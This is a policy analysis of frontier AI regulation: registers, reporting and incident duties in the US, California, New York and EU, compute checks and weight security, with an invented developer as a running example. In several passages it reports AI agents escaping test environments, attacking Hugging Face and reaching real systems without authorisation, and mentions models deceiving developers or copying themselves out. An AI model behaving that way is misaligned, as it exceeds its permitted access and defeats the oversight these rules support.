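In 2024 McKernon and colleagues judged that existing schemes gave governments too little information about the models themselves. They proposed that each country keep its own register of frontier models, including some smaller models trained for dangerous fields such as biological weapons. Developers would register a model before giving the public access to it, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. They would also share the results of any tests they had run, but the register would not require any particular test, because McKernon and colleagues thought the available tests were too immature.

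An entry for an invented developer might look like this. The fields follow their proposal, with additions for training and internal use. The last column shows one possible division between public and confidential information.

| Field | Specimen entry | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Northfield AI, Inc.; company number; registered address | Public |
| Contacts | Duty officer reachable at any hour, and a deputy | Officials |
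| Model | Cedar family, version 4.0, with a unique register number | Public |
| Status | Training began 1 March; internal use from 20 April; release planned for 15 June | Officials until release, then public |
| Openness | Weights, data and code closed; access by chatbot and API | Public |
| Size | 3 × 10^12 parameters, of which 5 × 10^11 are active for each token | Officials |
| Training compute | 9 × 10^25 FLOP initially, plus 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | Public sees "above 10^26" |
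| Training data | 3 × 10^13 tokens of text, code and labelled images | Public sees the types |
| Architecture | General design, number of layers, any notable departure from standard designs | Officials |
| Hardware | 100,000 rented chips in one data centre | Officials |
| Security | Standards that protect the weights; date of last outside test | Officials |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of tests for biology, hacking and autonomy | Public sees a summary |
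| Purpose | General assistant, mainly for office work and programming | Public |
| Monitoring | Signs of misuse the developer watches for, and its response to each | Officials |

An official can check part of such an entry with simple arithmetic. Six times the active parameters times the training tokens gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure for initial training. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 100,000 chips need 26 days to do that much work, so the dates should be consistent with that. A developer that wanted to understate its compute would have to falsify several fields consistently, and one of them, the number of rented chips, also appears in someone else's records.

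The proposal would accept a compute figure within 10% of an independent estimate. That seems fair for an entry already on the register, but the same tolerance should not apply to deciding who must register. It would let Northfield report its 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP as 9.9 × 10^25 and fall below the American threshold.

### When a new version needs a new entry

OpenAI's GPT-3 was a family of eight models when it was published, and by 2024 McKernon and colleagues counted at least fifty under that name. If every version needed a full entry in the registry, a developer that changed its model weekly would have to file 52 a year. McKernon and colleagues borrow a solution from the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets a manufacturer register a medicine once when only the dose differs. Similar models would share a family entry. A version would need its own full entry if it exceeded the family's most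 capable member by 20% in size, compute or training data, or on a test of a dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer would only have to report the version's name. After two years, new versions would have to start a new family.

The effect of the 20% threshold depends on which version it is measured against. If each version uses 15% more compute than the one before and is compared only with that one, no version ever triggers a full entry. After five versions the compute has doubled (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01), but the register still describes the original model. A drafter can avoid this by comparing each version with the last full entry. The second version would then trigger a new entry, because it uses 32% more compute than the original.

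Size and compute are also poor guides to the changes that matter most, because fine-tuning that takes little compute can alter what a model will do. The test of dangerous abilities was supposed to catch such cases, but McKernon and colleagues conceded that reliable tests did not yet exist. The law could instead require a full entry whenever a version crosses a capability threshold in its developer's safety framework, however little compute it took. That would leave part of the decision to the developer. The New York State Legislature already does this for the reports that large developers must publish with each "substantially modified" model, by letting each developer set out in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

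Developers could reduce their paperwork by registering all their models as one family. The proposal would discourage this by holding every model in a family to the security requirements of its most capable member, which would make it expensive to register a small, harmless model with a dangerous one.

### Runs that fail and models that stay inside

McKernon and colleagues chose public release as the registration deadline because an earlier entry would be less accurate and would burden developers with records of models they never release. They recognised that a model could do harm before release, and that other industries register earlier, with drug companies doing so before clinical trials and nuclear operators from the design stage.

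Their choice to start registration at release looks weaker now. Spangler describes several cases in 2026 in which developers' AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. If an unreleased model had been involved in such an incident, the register would have had no entry for it when officials most needed to know whose it was and whom to call.

A two-stage entry would avoid most of the trade-off. When a large run starts, the developer files a short notice with its name, the planned compute, the site and an emergency contact. It files the full entry before release or extensive internal use, whichever comes first. If the run fails, the developer changes the status to "abandoned" and has no further duties unless it keeps the weights. A run planned at 9 × 10^25 FLOP that stops at 40% has still used 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the EU's threshold, and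 the partly trained model may be worth stealing. The short notice should therefore stay open until the developer finishes or deletes the model.

### Confidentiality and theft

A thief who broke into the register would learn where every developer trains, how each protects its weights, and what is unusual about each design. Getting that information would otherwise take a separate break-in at each company. The thief could not run anyone's model, because the register doesn't hold weights. McKernon and colleagues would limit the risk mainly by collecting less information. They propose architecture descriptions detailed enough for an expert to tell a model from similar ones, but not to rebuild it.

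For the most sensitive fields, a drafter could go further and let the developer keep the document and file only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the document that doesn't reveal its contents but changes if anyone alters a single character. An inspector could later recompute the hash to confirm that the developer hasn't rewritten its security plan after a theft. Officials couldn't use the hash to tell whether the plan was any good or whether anyone followed it, and they couldn't search or compare documents they didn't hold. New York has a cruder precedent, which requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted text for five years.

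Sharing confidential reports makes them harder to protect, because each extra copy could be stolen. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would presumably be safer than each state building its own system, but it would again put many companies' secrets in one place.

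### Models that nobody registers

A developer with something to hide has the most reason to stay off a register. To enforce registration, McKernon and colleagues would add fines linked to turnover, but they rely mainly on customers. Businesses would have to check that any frontier model they use is registered, and would face fines themselves if they didn't. Each registered model would have a public number and a digital certificate. A phone maker or a search engine would then demand proof of registration without any official having to investigate.

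A customer who finds no entry for a model in the register can't tell whether the developer broke the law or the model is too small to require registration, because developers increasingly keep the relevant numbers secret. McKernon and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee in their contracts that a model is either registered or exempt. This should work for large corporate customers, but it does nothing about models that a company uses only internally and little about open weights that individuals download. For those, officials need other leads, such as a compute provider's records of a very large rental or a tip from an employee. In September, New York's attorney general publicised a whistleblower portal for technology workers who know of dangerous AI development.

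McKernon and colleagues would also let developers show the public a symbol of registration, which they compare to the padlock that web browsers used to mark an encrypted connection. But many people took the padlock to mean that the website was trustworthy, and a government symbol on a model that no official has tested could mislead people in the same way.

### Whether registration drifts into licensing

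Opponents of registration worry that officials will gradually turn the register into a permit system. McKernon and colleagues deny that their register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they say it could later make possible licensing, compulsory off switches and, in extreme cases, pauses in development. If the office could reject an entry, their customer rule would already make registration close to a licence, because a developer without a registration number could hardly sell to businesses.

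Registration has turned into approval outside China too. Under the US pesticide law of 1947, a manufacturer could insist on registering a product even if the Agriculture Department objected. Congress removed that right in 1964, and pesticide "registration" today means the government has reviewed and approved the product.

Supporters can reply that Congress acted openly and needed 17 years and a new statute to make that change. A register also gives legislators evidence, which may show that a licence is unnecessary or that only a few models need one. The EU's chemicals law requires companies to register every substance they make or import above one tonne a year, but to get authorisation only for the most worrying ones. McKernon and colleagues add that governments with early information can intervene lightly, before a problem grows and requires heavier rules. A legislature that wants a licence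 can also write one directly, as the MONITOR Act's sponsor has done.

This reply is convincing only if the statute keeps registration separate from approval. It should fix the list of fields in the filing, let the office reject a filing only because it is incomplete, and treat the filing as accepted if the office doesn't respond within, say, ten days. New York's law has no approval step, so for now it creates only a register. But because the office can add to the required contents, it could in principle keep asking for more, and a developer whose statement it considered incomplete would have no right to operate in the state.

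## Reporting training, deployment and incidents

Once a developer has registered, reporting duties require it to keep telling officials which models it plans to train, what its tests found and what has gone wrong. Suppose Northfield AI, the invented developer in the specimen register entry, earns more than $500 million a year. It starts training its Cedar 4.0 model on 1 March 2027, begins using it internally on 20 April and releases it to the public on 15 June. Northfield would owe very different reports under the lapsed federal scheme, the two state laws and the EU's rules.

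| Stage | US order of 2023 and draft rule of 2024 (lapsed) | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training | Quarterly notice | Nothing | Notice to the Commission |
| Completed training | Answers on the run, its security and who holds the weights | Nothing | Nothing further until release |
| Test results | Results of adversarial tests | Public summary at release | Detailed account at release |
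| Internal use | Only if officials ask | Summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment, normally every three months | Described in the model report |
| Release | No separate report | Public transparency report | Confidential model report |
| Later changes | Next quarterly notice, if the new training is large enough | New transparency report if the change is substantial | Updated model report |
| Incidents | Only if officials ask | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, 24 hours in both if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

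### The federal scheme of 2023 and 2024

President Biden's order based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industries that matter to national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten national security. Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

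A company had to describe its current and planned training, how it protected that training from attack, who held the model weights and how it secured them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed to make this a quarterly requirement. A company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 FLOP or planned one within six months. The bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that in each of the next seven quarters. The bureau expected the rule to cover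 no more than 15 companies.

The power to ask questions was the best part of the design, because officials could change the questions as the technology changed. The reporting schedule was weaker. Notices were due quarterly, on the fifteenth of January, April, July and October. If Northfield decided in December to start a training run in March, the bureau would know by 15 January and could have its answers before training began. But if Northfield decided on 20 January, its next notice wouldn't be due until 15 April, after the initial training on 100,000 chips had finished on 27 March. The EU's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission mostly avoids this problem.

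Critics argued that Congress had written the Defense Production Act to secure military supplies, and that a permanent reporting system for commercial software went too far beyond that purpose. Supporters could cite the act's broad power to survey industry, which the bureau had long used in other sectors. No court settled the question before President Trump revoked the order and the draft rule lapsed.

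### Reporting duties under state and EU law

California already requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the report must contain mostly basic product information: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its safety framework. It may put all this in the system card, the technical document that most leading developers already publish with a model.

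Neither state requires the report to include training compute, model size or hardware. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 says that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", and Gluck notes that neither law expressly requires any specific test. Two developers could therefore comply with reports of very different value. The duty does at least set a deadline for the report, whereas Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing an experimental version in March 2025.

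Both laws also require large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. In California, the developer may choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), but in New York the state office has to agree to the change. Cedar would be in internal use for only eight weeks before release, so the public report on 15 June might be the first document either state receives about it.

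The EU requires more. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary but gives developers an accepted way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model with systemic risk on the European market. A signatory that needs longer can send an interim report and finish the full one within 15 working days.

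The report covers how the developer trained the model, how the model behaves and how the developer expects people to use it, including to build or test other models. The developer has to justify its view that the remaining risks are acceptable and say what would invalidate that justification. The report also includes any reports from outside evaluators. The developer normally updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if something undermines the original reasoning.

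The code also calls for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If Northfield writes that Cedar refused 98% of requests for help with dangerous pathogens, an official can read some of those requests and see whether they were realistic. But five is a small sample. If a fifth of the test questions were badly designed, the official would have a 67% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.8^5), and if one in twenty were, only a 23% chance.

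### Who should receive what

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should send safety-critical information to governments, other developers and independent experts, and adjust the level of detail for each recipient. A government needs enough detail to judge a risk and respond. Other developers need to know about a newly discovered danger and how to reduce it, because their own models may have the same flaw. An independent biologist may be better able than either to judge whether a model's advice on a virus is dangerous.

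Suppose Northfield finds a prompt that makes Cedar ignore its safety training, and suspects the prompt also works on rival models. Under this approach, officials would get the test results, rivals would get the prompt and the fix, and outside experts would get the outputs they needed to assess the harm. The public would learn about the problem once the developers had fixed it. Kolt and colleagues suggest withholding names or commercially sensitive details from recipients who don't need them, and think developers could start reporting voluntarily before a law requires it.

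Both state laws let officials pass incident reports to other public bodies, but neither requires anyone to warn other developers.

### Weights stolen on a Monday

At 10:00 on Monday 4 October 2027, Northfield discovers that an intruder has copied Cedar's weights. As far as anyone knows, nobody has been hurt. Northfield does not have to file an incident report with California or New York, because both states' laws count the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

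On Friday at 15:00, Northfield learns that the thieves used Cedar to disable a hospital's computers and that a patient died as a result. The theft now meets the definition, and the state deadlines start.

| Recipient | Deadline for the theft alone | Deadline once Northfield knows of the death |
|---|---|---|
| New York's Department of Financial Services | None | Monday 11 October, 15:00 |
| Cal OES | None | Saturday 23 October |
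| Police or another suitable authority, under either state's law | None | Saturday 9 October, 15:00, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Office, under the code | Saturday 9 October | Monday 18 October for the death, or Sunday 10 October if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure |

The 24-hour rule applies only when a "critical safety incident" puts lives in danger, and on a literal reading the theft doesn't become one until somebody is hurt. So if the thieves threaten on Wednesday to attack the hospital, these laws wouldn't require Northfield to call the police, even though lives are plainly in danger. Northfield would presumably call them anyway.

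The two states' deadlines also run from different events. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. If Northfield strongly suspects on Friday that the attackers used Cedar, but its investigators confirm this only on 22 October, it could argue that its report to California isn't due until 6 November. That argument would be much harder to make in New York, where a reasonable belief is enough.

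The New York State Legislature and California require the same four items in the notice. Northfield's could be this short:

- Date of the incident: Weights copied on 4 October 2027; death on 8 October.
- Why it qualifies: Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that resulted in a death.
- What happened: An intruder used an employee's password to copy Cedar 4.0. Attackers then used the model to disable a hospital's computers.
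- Connected with internal use: No.

Under the EU code, a developer reports much more, including the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, the developer's response and its recommendations to the authorities. The developer updates the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In California and New York, a developer may amend its first notice but doesn't have to. New York's office could ask for more by regulation.

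A bill in Congress would cover the theft itself. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), would give developers seven days to report security breaches, dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Northfield's report would be due on Monday 11 October. The department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases. The department would also decide, in a later rule, which models the law covers.

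### Checking the compute figure

If a developer rents its chips, officials can use the compute provider's records to help check the training compute that the developer reports. Northfield reports 9 × 10^25 FLOP for Cedar's initial training. The provider's bill shows 100,000 chips for 26 days, or about 62 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, the chips could have done at most 2.25 × 10^26 operations. Northfield's figure therefore implies that they ran at 40% of full speed, which is plausible. If Northfield had reported half as much, the implied rate would be 20%, and officials would have good reason to ask why it used such an expensive cluster so inefficiently.

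A bill for chip-hours can't establish whether a training run close to the reporting threshold crossed it. If chip utilization could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the same chip-hours could mean anything from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the American threshold. The bill also doesn't show what the chips were doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers help verify developers' reports, partly with technical data they already collect. Large training runs tend to keep thousands of chips busy together for weeks, constantly exchanging data, and a provider can often see such patterns without reading the customer's files.

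Yonadav Shavit suggested a more exact method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The developer keeps a record of the training run, and the chips occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights. An inspector picks a few short stretches of the run between saved points, repeats each one and checks that the result matches. At $2 a chip-hour, repeating 0.1% of Cedar's initial training would cost about $125,000, compared with $125 million for the whole run. But the inspector would need access to the weights and training data, which developers guard closely. The chips would also need trustworthy logging, or the developer could leave a whole run out of the record.

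Developers can make these checks harder by splitting a run between two providers, each of which sees only half, or by using their own data centres. If the run is split, an official could add up the two providers' records. If the developer uses its own data centres, electricity bills give a rough check. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, Cedar's initial training would use some 87 gigawatt-hours, which a utility would certainly notice. The simplest rule would require the developer to attach its provider's statement of chip-hours to the report, or its own meter readings if it owns the site. California and New York would have to require developers to report compute before they could use either kind of record.

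### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Developers object that detailed reports could reveal their methods to competitors. California and New York let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records laws. California's officials must "strongly consider" such risks when they pass reports on, while New York's office "may consider" them. These rules protect companies reasonably well, but outsiders can't tell whether a developer has reported an incident.

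A second objection comes from the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that require a business to disclose plain facts about its products, but less tolerant of laws that require its opinion on a contested subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

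On that reasoning, a state should be able to require developers to report the date of a theft or the compute used in a training run. Requiring a summary of catastrophic risk is more open to legal challenge, since experts disagree about how large the risk is. A state could reply that the developer only has to disclose its own assessment, in its own words, and that confidential reports to a regulator are different from public statements. Drafters can put facts and judgements in separate sections, so that a court could strike down one and leave the other.

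### The first year of reports in California

Nobody outside the state government knows how many incident reports California has received under SB 53. Cal OES will publish its first annual report in 2027 at the earliest, with anonymised and combined figures.

The best available numbers on incident disclosure come from a lawsuit. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. According to the complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The larger figure came from an investigation that included a subpoena, and it isn't public whether OpenAI had reported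 any of the incidents to Cal OES.

The developer may not have had to report the Hugging Face attack, because SB 53 did not cover it, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack apparently caused neither. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that agents that broke through the controls hadn't deceived anyone.

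This is a serious flaw in a law meant to produce early evidence. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". If it was, reports of earlier escapes would have been more useful to officials than any report of the attack itself. The attack lasted about two and a half days, so a developer could have met California's 15-day deadline, or New York's 72-hour deadline had it been in force, by reporting after the attack was over.

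OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, a state government plan recommended expanding incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The obvious amendment would cover any theft of weights and any escape from a test environment, whether or not anyone is hurt.

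The public reports have been more useful, at least to people who read them closely. In February 2026 the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The group could make a specific accusation because it could compare the framework with the model's system card.

Officials may struggle to do the same with the confidential reports. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* says that the law "suddenly makes Cal OES an important governing body for frontier AI", though the agency usually responds to emergencies such as fires and earthquakes. Reports arrive through a portal on the page of its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The agency has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped to write the report by Ziosi and colleagues. The statute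 requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports. It doesn't expressly require anyone to review the internal-use summaries, which contain the only regular information about unreleased models. Nor does it expressly let the agency send questions back to developers, as the federal proposal would have done.

Broader reporting would add to this work. If five developers each reported 80 incidents a year and an analyst spent three days on each, Cal OES would need 1,200 working days, or five to six full-time analysts. California can afford that, but the agency would have to recruit people whom AI companies also want to hire. Ziosi and colleagues identify how to sort incident information as one of the main choices the state now faces. California could ask for a four-line notice of every escape or theft within 72 hours, and require a full account with the cause, the logs and the developer's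 response only for incidents that caused harm or that an analyst selects.

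## Proving that model weights are secure

A developer can report a theft only after the thief has the model. A security duty is meant to prevent the theft, so an official enforcing it needs some way to tell whether the developer's precautions work.

### What thieves can take

Stolen credentials, such as passwords and API keys, work only until the developer cancels them. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained an API key through a security flaw. They used it to reach models that weren't part of their job, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access lasted several weeks, and that for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic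 ended the access the day it discovered it, and nobody took any weights.

A developer can't disable a stolen copy of the weights, and some of its safeguards are separate programs that wouldn't be included in that copy. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable's filters block more. Anthropic released Fable generally and limited Mythos to invited users, but anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos.

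Training code and know-how are harder to guard than weights because they are spread over documents, conversations and people's memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal such code and know-how. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with uploading hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account. Someone who steals only know-how still has to pay for a training run, which is partly why security duties focus on weights.

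*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. It counts one known leak of a leading model, or arguably two: Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French developer Mistral. Neither leak required a break-in, because researchers already had access to LLaMA, and Mistral blamed its leak on a customer's employee.

### RAND's five security levels

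RAND interviewed about 30 experts and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. Each level adds measures to those of the level below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
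| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Access only through software that resists copying; several people approve sensitive actions; elite outside testers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data; chips that shield the weights during use; four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

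The limit on outgoing data at SL4 relies on weights being much larger than most other secrets. Cedar 4.0, the model of the invented developer Northfield AI, has 3 × 10^12 weights, which take up six terabytes at two bytes each. Over a 10-gigabit connection, a thief could copy them in 80 minutes. If the hardware lets out at most one megabyte a second, copying takes 69 days. A thief who compressed each weight to half a byte, losing some quality, would need 17 days, so Northfield would still have to notice the leak within that time. The same limit leaves room for about 250,000 tokens of ordinary text a second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

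The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with developers' security staff, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), compares the attacker to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

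It is hard to say where developers stand on this scale because, as the task force's lead said in the talk *Security*, their actual levels are not publicly stated anywhere. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to at least its own "ASL-3" protections, which it expects to guard against opportunistic theft. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4 across the industry, but it won't commit to that unilaterally. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also used RAND's levels, recommending up to SL4 for models that reach certain capabilities. Neither company's statement is a claim to meet SL4.

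### Four ways to write the duty

| Duty | What would count as proof | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Describe your practices (California, New York) | A published framework and later statements about following it | Weak practices, honestly described |
| Meet a stated goal (EU code) | A confidential report matching each measure to the named attackers | Attackers left out of the goal, and measures that fail in use |
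| Follow a prescribed standard | A certificate, backed by inspection of buildings and settings | Weaknesses that aren't on the list |
| Pass an independent test | A report on outsiders' attempts to take the weights | Attacks the testers had no time, skill or permission to try |

According to the text reproduced by AGORA, California requires large developers to describe their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders. "Unreleased" presumably includes the weights of a model sold through an API, since the developer gives customers access to the model without releasing its weights, but the law should say so. Gluck notes that New York's wording is nearly identical.

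The law also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague ones. If Northfield promises two approvals for every transfer of weights, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million when someone skips one. A competitor that promises "appropriate controls" faces almost no risk of a penalty.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, only some of which concerned security. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and vague wording made it hard to tell whether companies had kept their commitments. The study scored only written commitments, so a company's actual security may be better or worse than its framework suggests.

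The EU code calls for more. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It then adopts a list of measures, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The listed measures include a register of every device that stores the weights and a check of access rights at least every six months. The signatory's model report explains how its measures meet its security goal and how far they align with guidance such as RAND's. An official can easily spot and challenge a gap in such a report, for example if Northfield says it will stop criminal syndicates but has no plan for a bribed employee.

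But the signatory decides whether it expects attacks by states. It can also define insiders narrowly, leaving out cloud technicians who have no authorised access to the weights but can reach the machines that process them. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are freely available. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. If the gap were similar for other abilities, closed models would start to become exempt from the security commitment little more than half a year after release.

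A prescribed standard leaves the developer less choice. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no external connection. The enclaves would run only approved code, and critical operations would need two people. An inspector can check much of this directly, for instance by tracing cables. RAND warns that a company may work through the list and neglect its own weak points. The list can also be incomplete, as in the Thiergart draft, which has no measures aimed specifically at a misaligned model that tries to copy itself to outside computers, a danger the EU code covers.

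Only a test shows whether the precautions can stop someone who is trying to defeat them. At SL3, RAND would give an elite outside team substantial funding, the system's design and code, and the access of an insider. Even if that team fails, the result is weaker evidence of security than it seems. If ten independent attempts each had a 26% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 5% of the time, and a determined state can try more than ten times.

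Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to require both testing and embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Embedded evaluators could see whether staff follow the rules on an ordinary day, which a scheduled test can't show. They would also add to the number of insiders the developer has to vet and restrict.

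### An evidence file for one claim

Nobody can test the claim that "our weights are secure". A narrower claim is testable once the developer has defined its terms. Northfield might put it this way: between 1 March and 31 May 2027, no employee, contractor or cloud technician acting alone could move a usable copy of Cedar 4.0 off the company's approved servers. Its file could be this short:

| Evidence | Specimen finding | Limits |
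|---|---|---|
| Register of copies | 14 copies on approved servers at two sites; a scan of other storage found none | The scan could miss a compressed or encrypted copy |
| Access records, 1 March to 31 May | 31 people used the weights through restricted software; a second person approved each of 212 transfers | Records show what people did, not what they could have done |
| Test by outsiders, 3 to 21 May | Five testers, using a researcher's account and then an administrator's, failed to remove a six-terabyte dummy file | Three weeks; no bribery and no entry to the buildings |
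| Configuration review, 24 to 28 May | The storage system refuses a transfer without two approvals, and changing that rule also takes two people | Covers the settings that week; assumes the software works as designed |
| Exceptions | An emergency account skipped the second approval until 26 May, when Northfield split its password between two people | The claim was false before that date |

In the last row, which matters most, Northfield has to withdraw the claim for the first twelve weeks, even though the access records for those weeks are clean. An official should probably trust a file more if it lists such a gap than if it lists none.

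The configuration review is stronger evidence than the access records because the claim is about what people could do. The reviewer should start with the administrators, since the claim is false if one of them can approve a request from a second account, switch off the logging or rewrite the approval rule. Executives need the same scrutiny. Anthropic recommends controls that restrain even the chief executive from misusing or modifying models that can automate AI research.

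The 212 approvals also need checking, because at more than two a day, the second person may have stopped reading them. Northfield could mix ten fake requests in with the real ones and report how many the approvers refused. It should use a dummy file for the outsiders' test, as in the example, because letting testers remove the real weights would create another copy that could be lost.

The file covers only a person acting alone. Two colluding employees could still take the model, and so could an outsider who had stolen two people's credentials. Northfield would need separate evidence for those cases and for each place where the model runs, including any customer's servers.

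### Undetected thefts, secrecy and scarce testers

A developer that has never discovered a theft may have missed one. RAND reports that most intrusions by the most capable groups go unnoticed for years. Anthropic learned of the contractors' API key from an outsider.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a contractor had misconfigured a test environment. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, and the Office of Rep. Casar asked which models and period those runs covered and whether the company could affirm that there were no other incidents. Officials should likewise ask any developer that reports no thefts of model weights what it checked and how far back it looked.

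Publishing the answers in full would help attackers. California's redaction rule lets developers withhold such details, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the claim, the reviewer's name, the date, the conclusion and the kinds of attack the test left out. Officials could read the settings and detailed findings on the developer's premises, so that there is no second copy to steal.

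There may not be enough qualified reviewers. At SL4, RAND wants testers with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, which few people outside government have. The EU code requires outside reviews only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and the developer judges whether it is. Ziosi and colleagues think California will have to strengthen its whole system for assessing developers.

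Few testers are needed, though. The chairs who drafted the EU code's security chapter assumed it would cover 5 to 15 developers. If 15 developers each had two tests a year, and each test took five people six weeks, the work would take 900 person-weeks a year, or about 20 full-time testers. A government could employ them itself if it paid salaries close to the industry's.

### What the highest level would cost

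At SL5, researchers couldn't work with the weights from an ordinary office or connect them to the internet. Thiergart and colleagues would require developers to use encrypted physical media to move large amounts of data between enclaves, and they concede that this may rule out training one model across several sites. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some wanted to limit access to the low tens, and others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. RAND also said developers would need new technology to serve customers at SL5. A law that required SL5 for every frontier model now would in effect stop companies from selling them.

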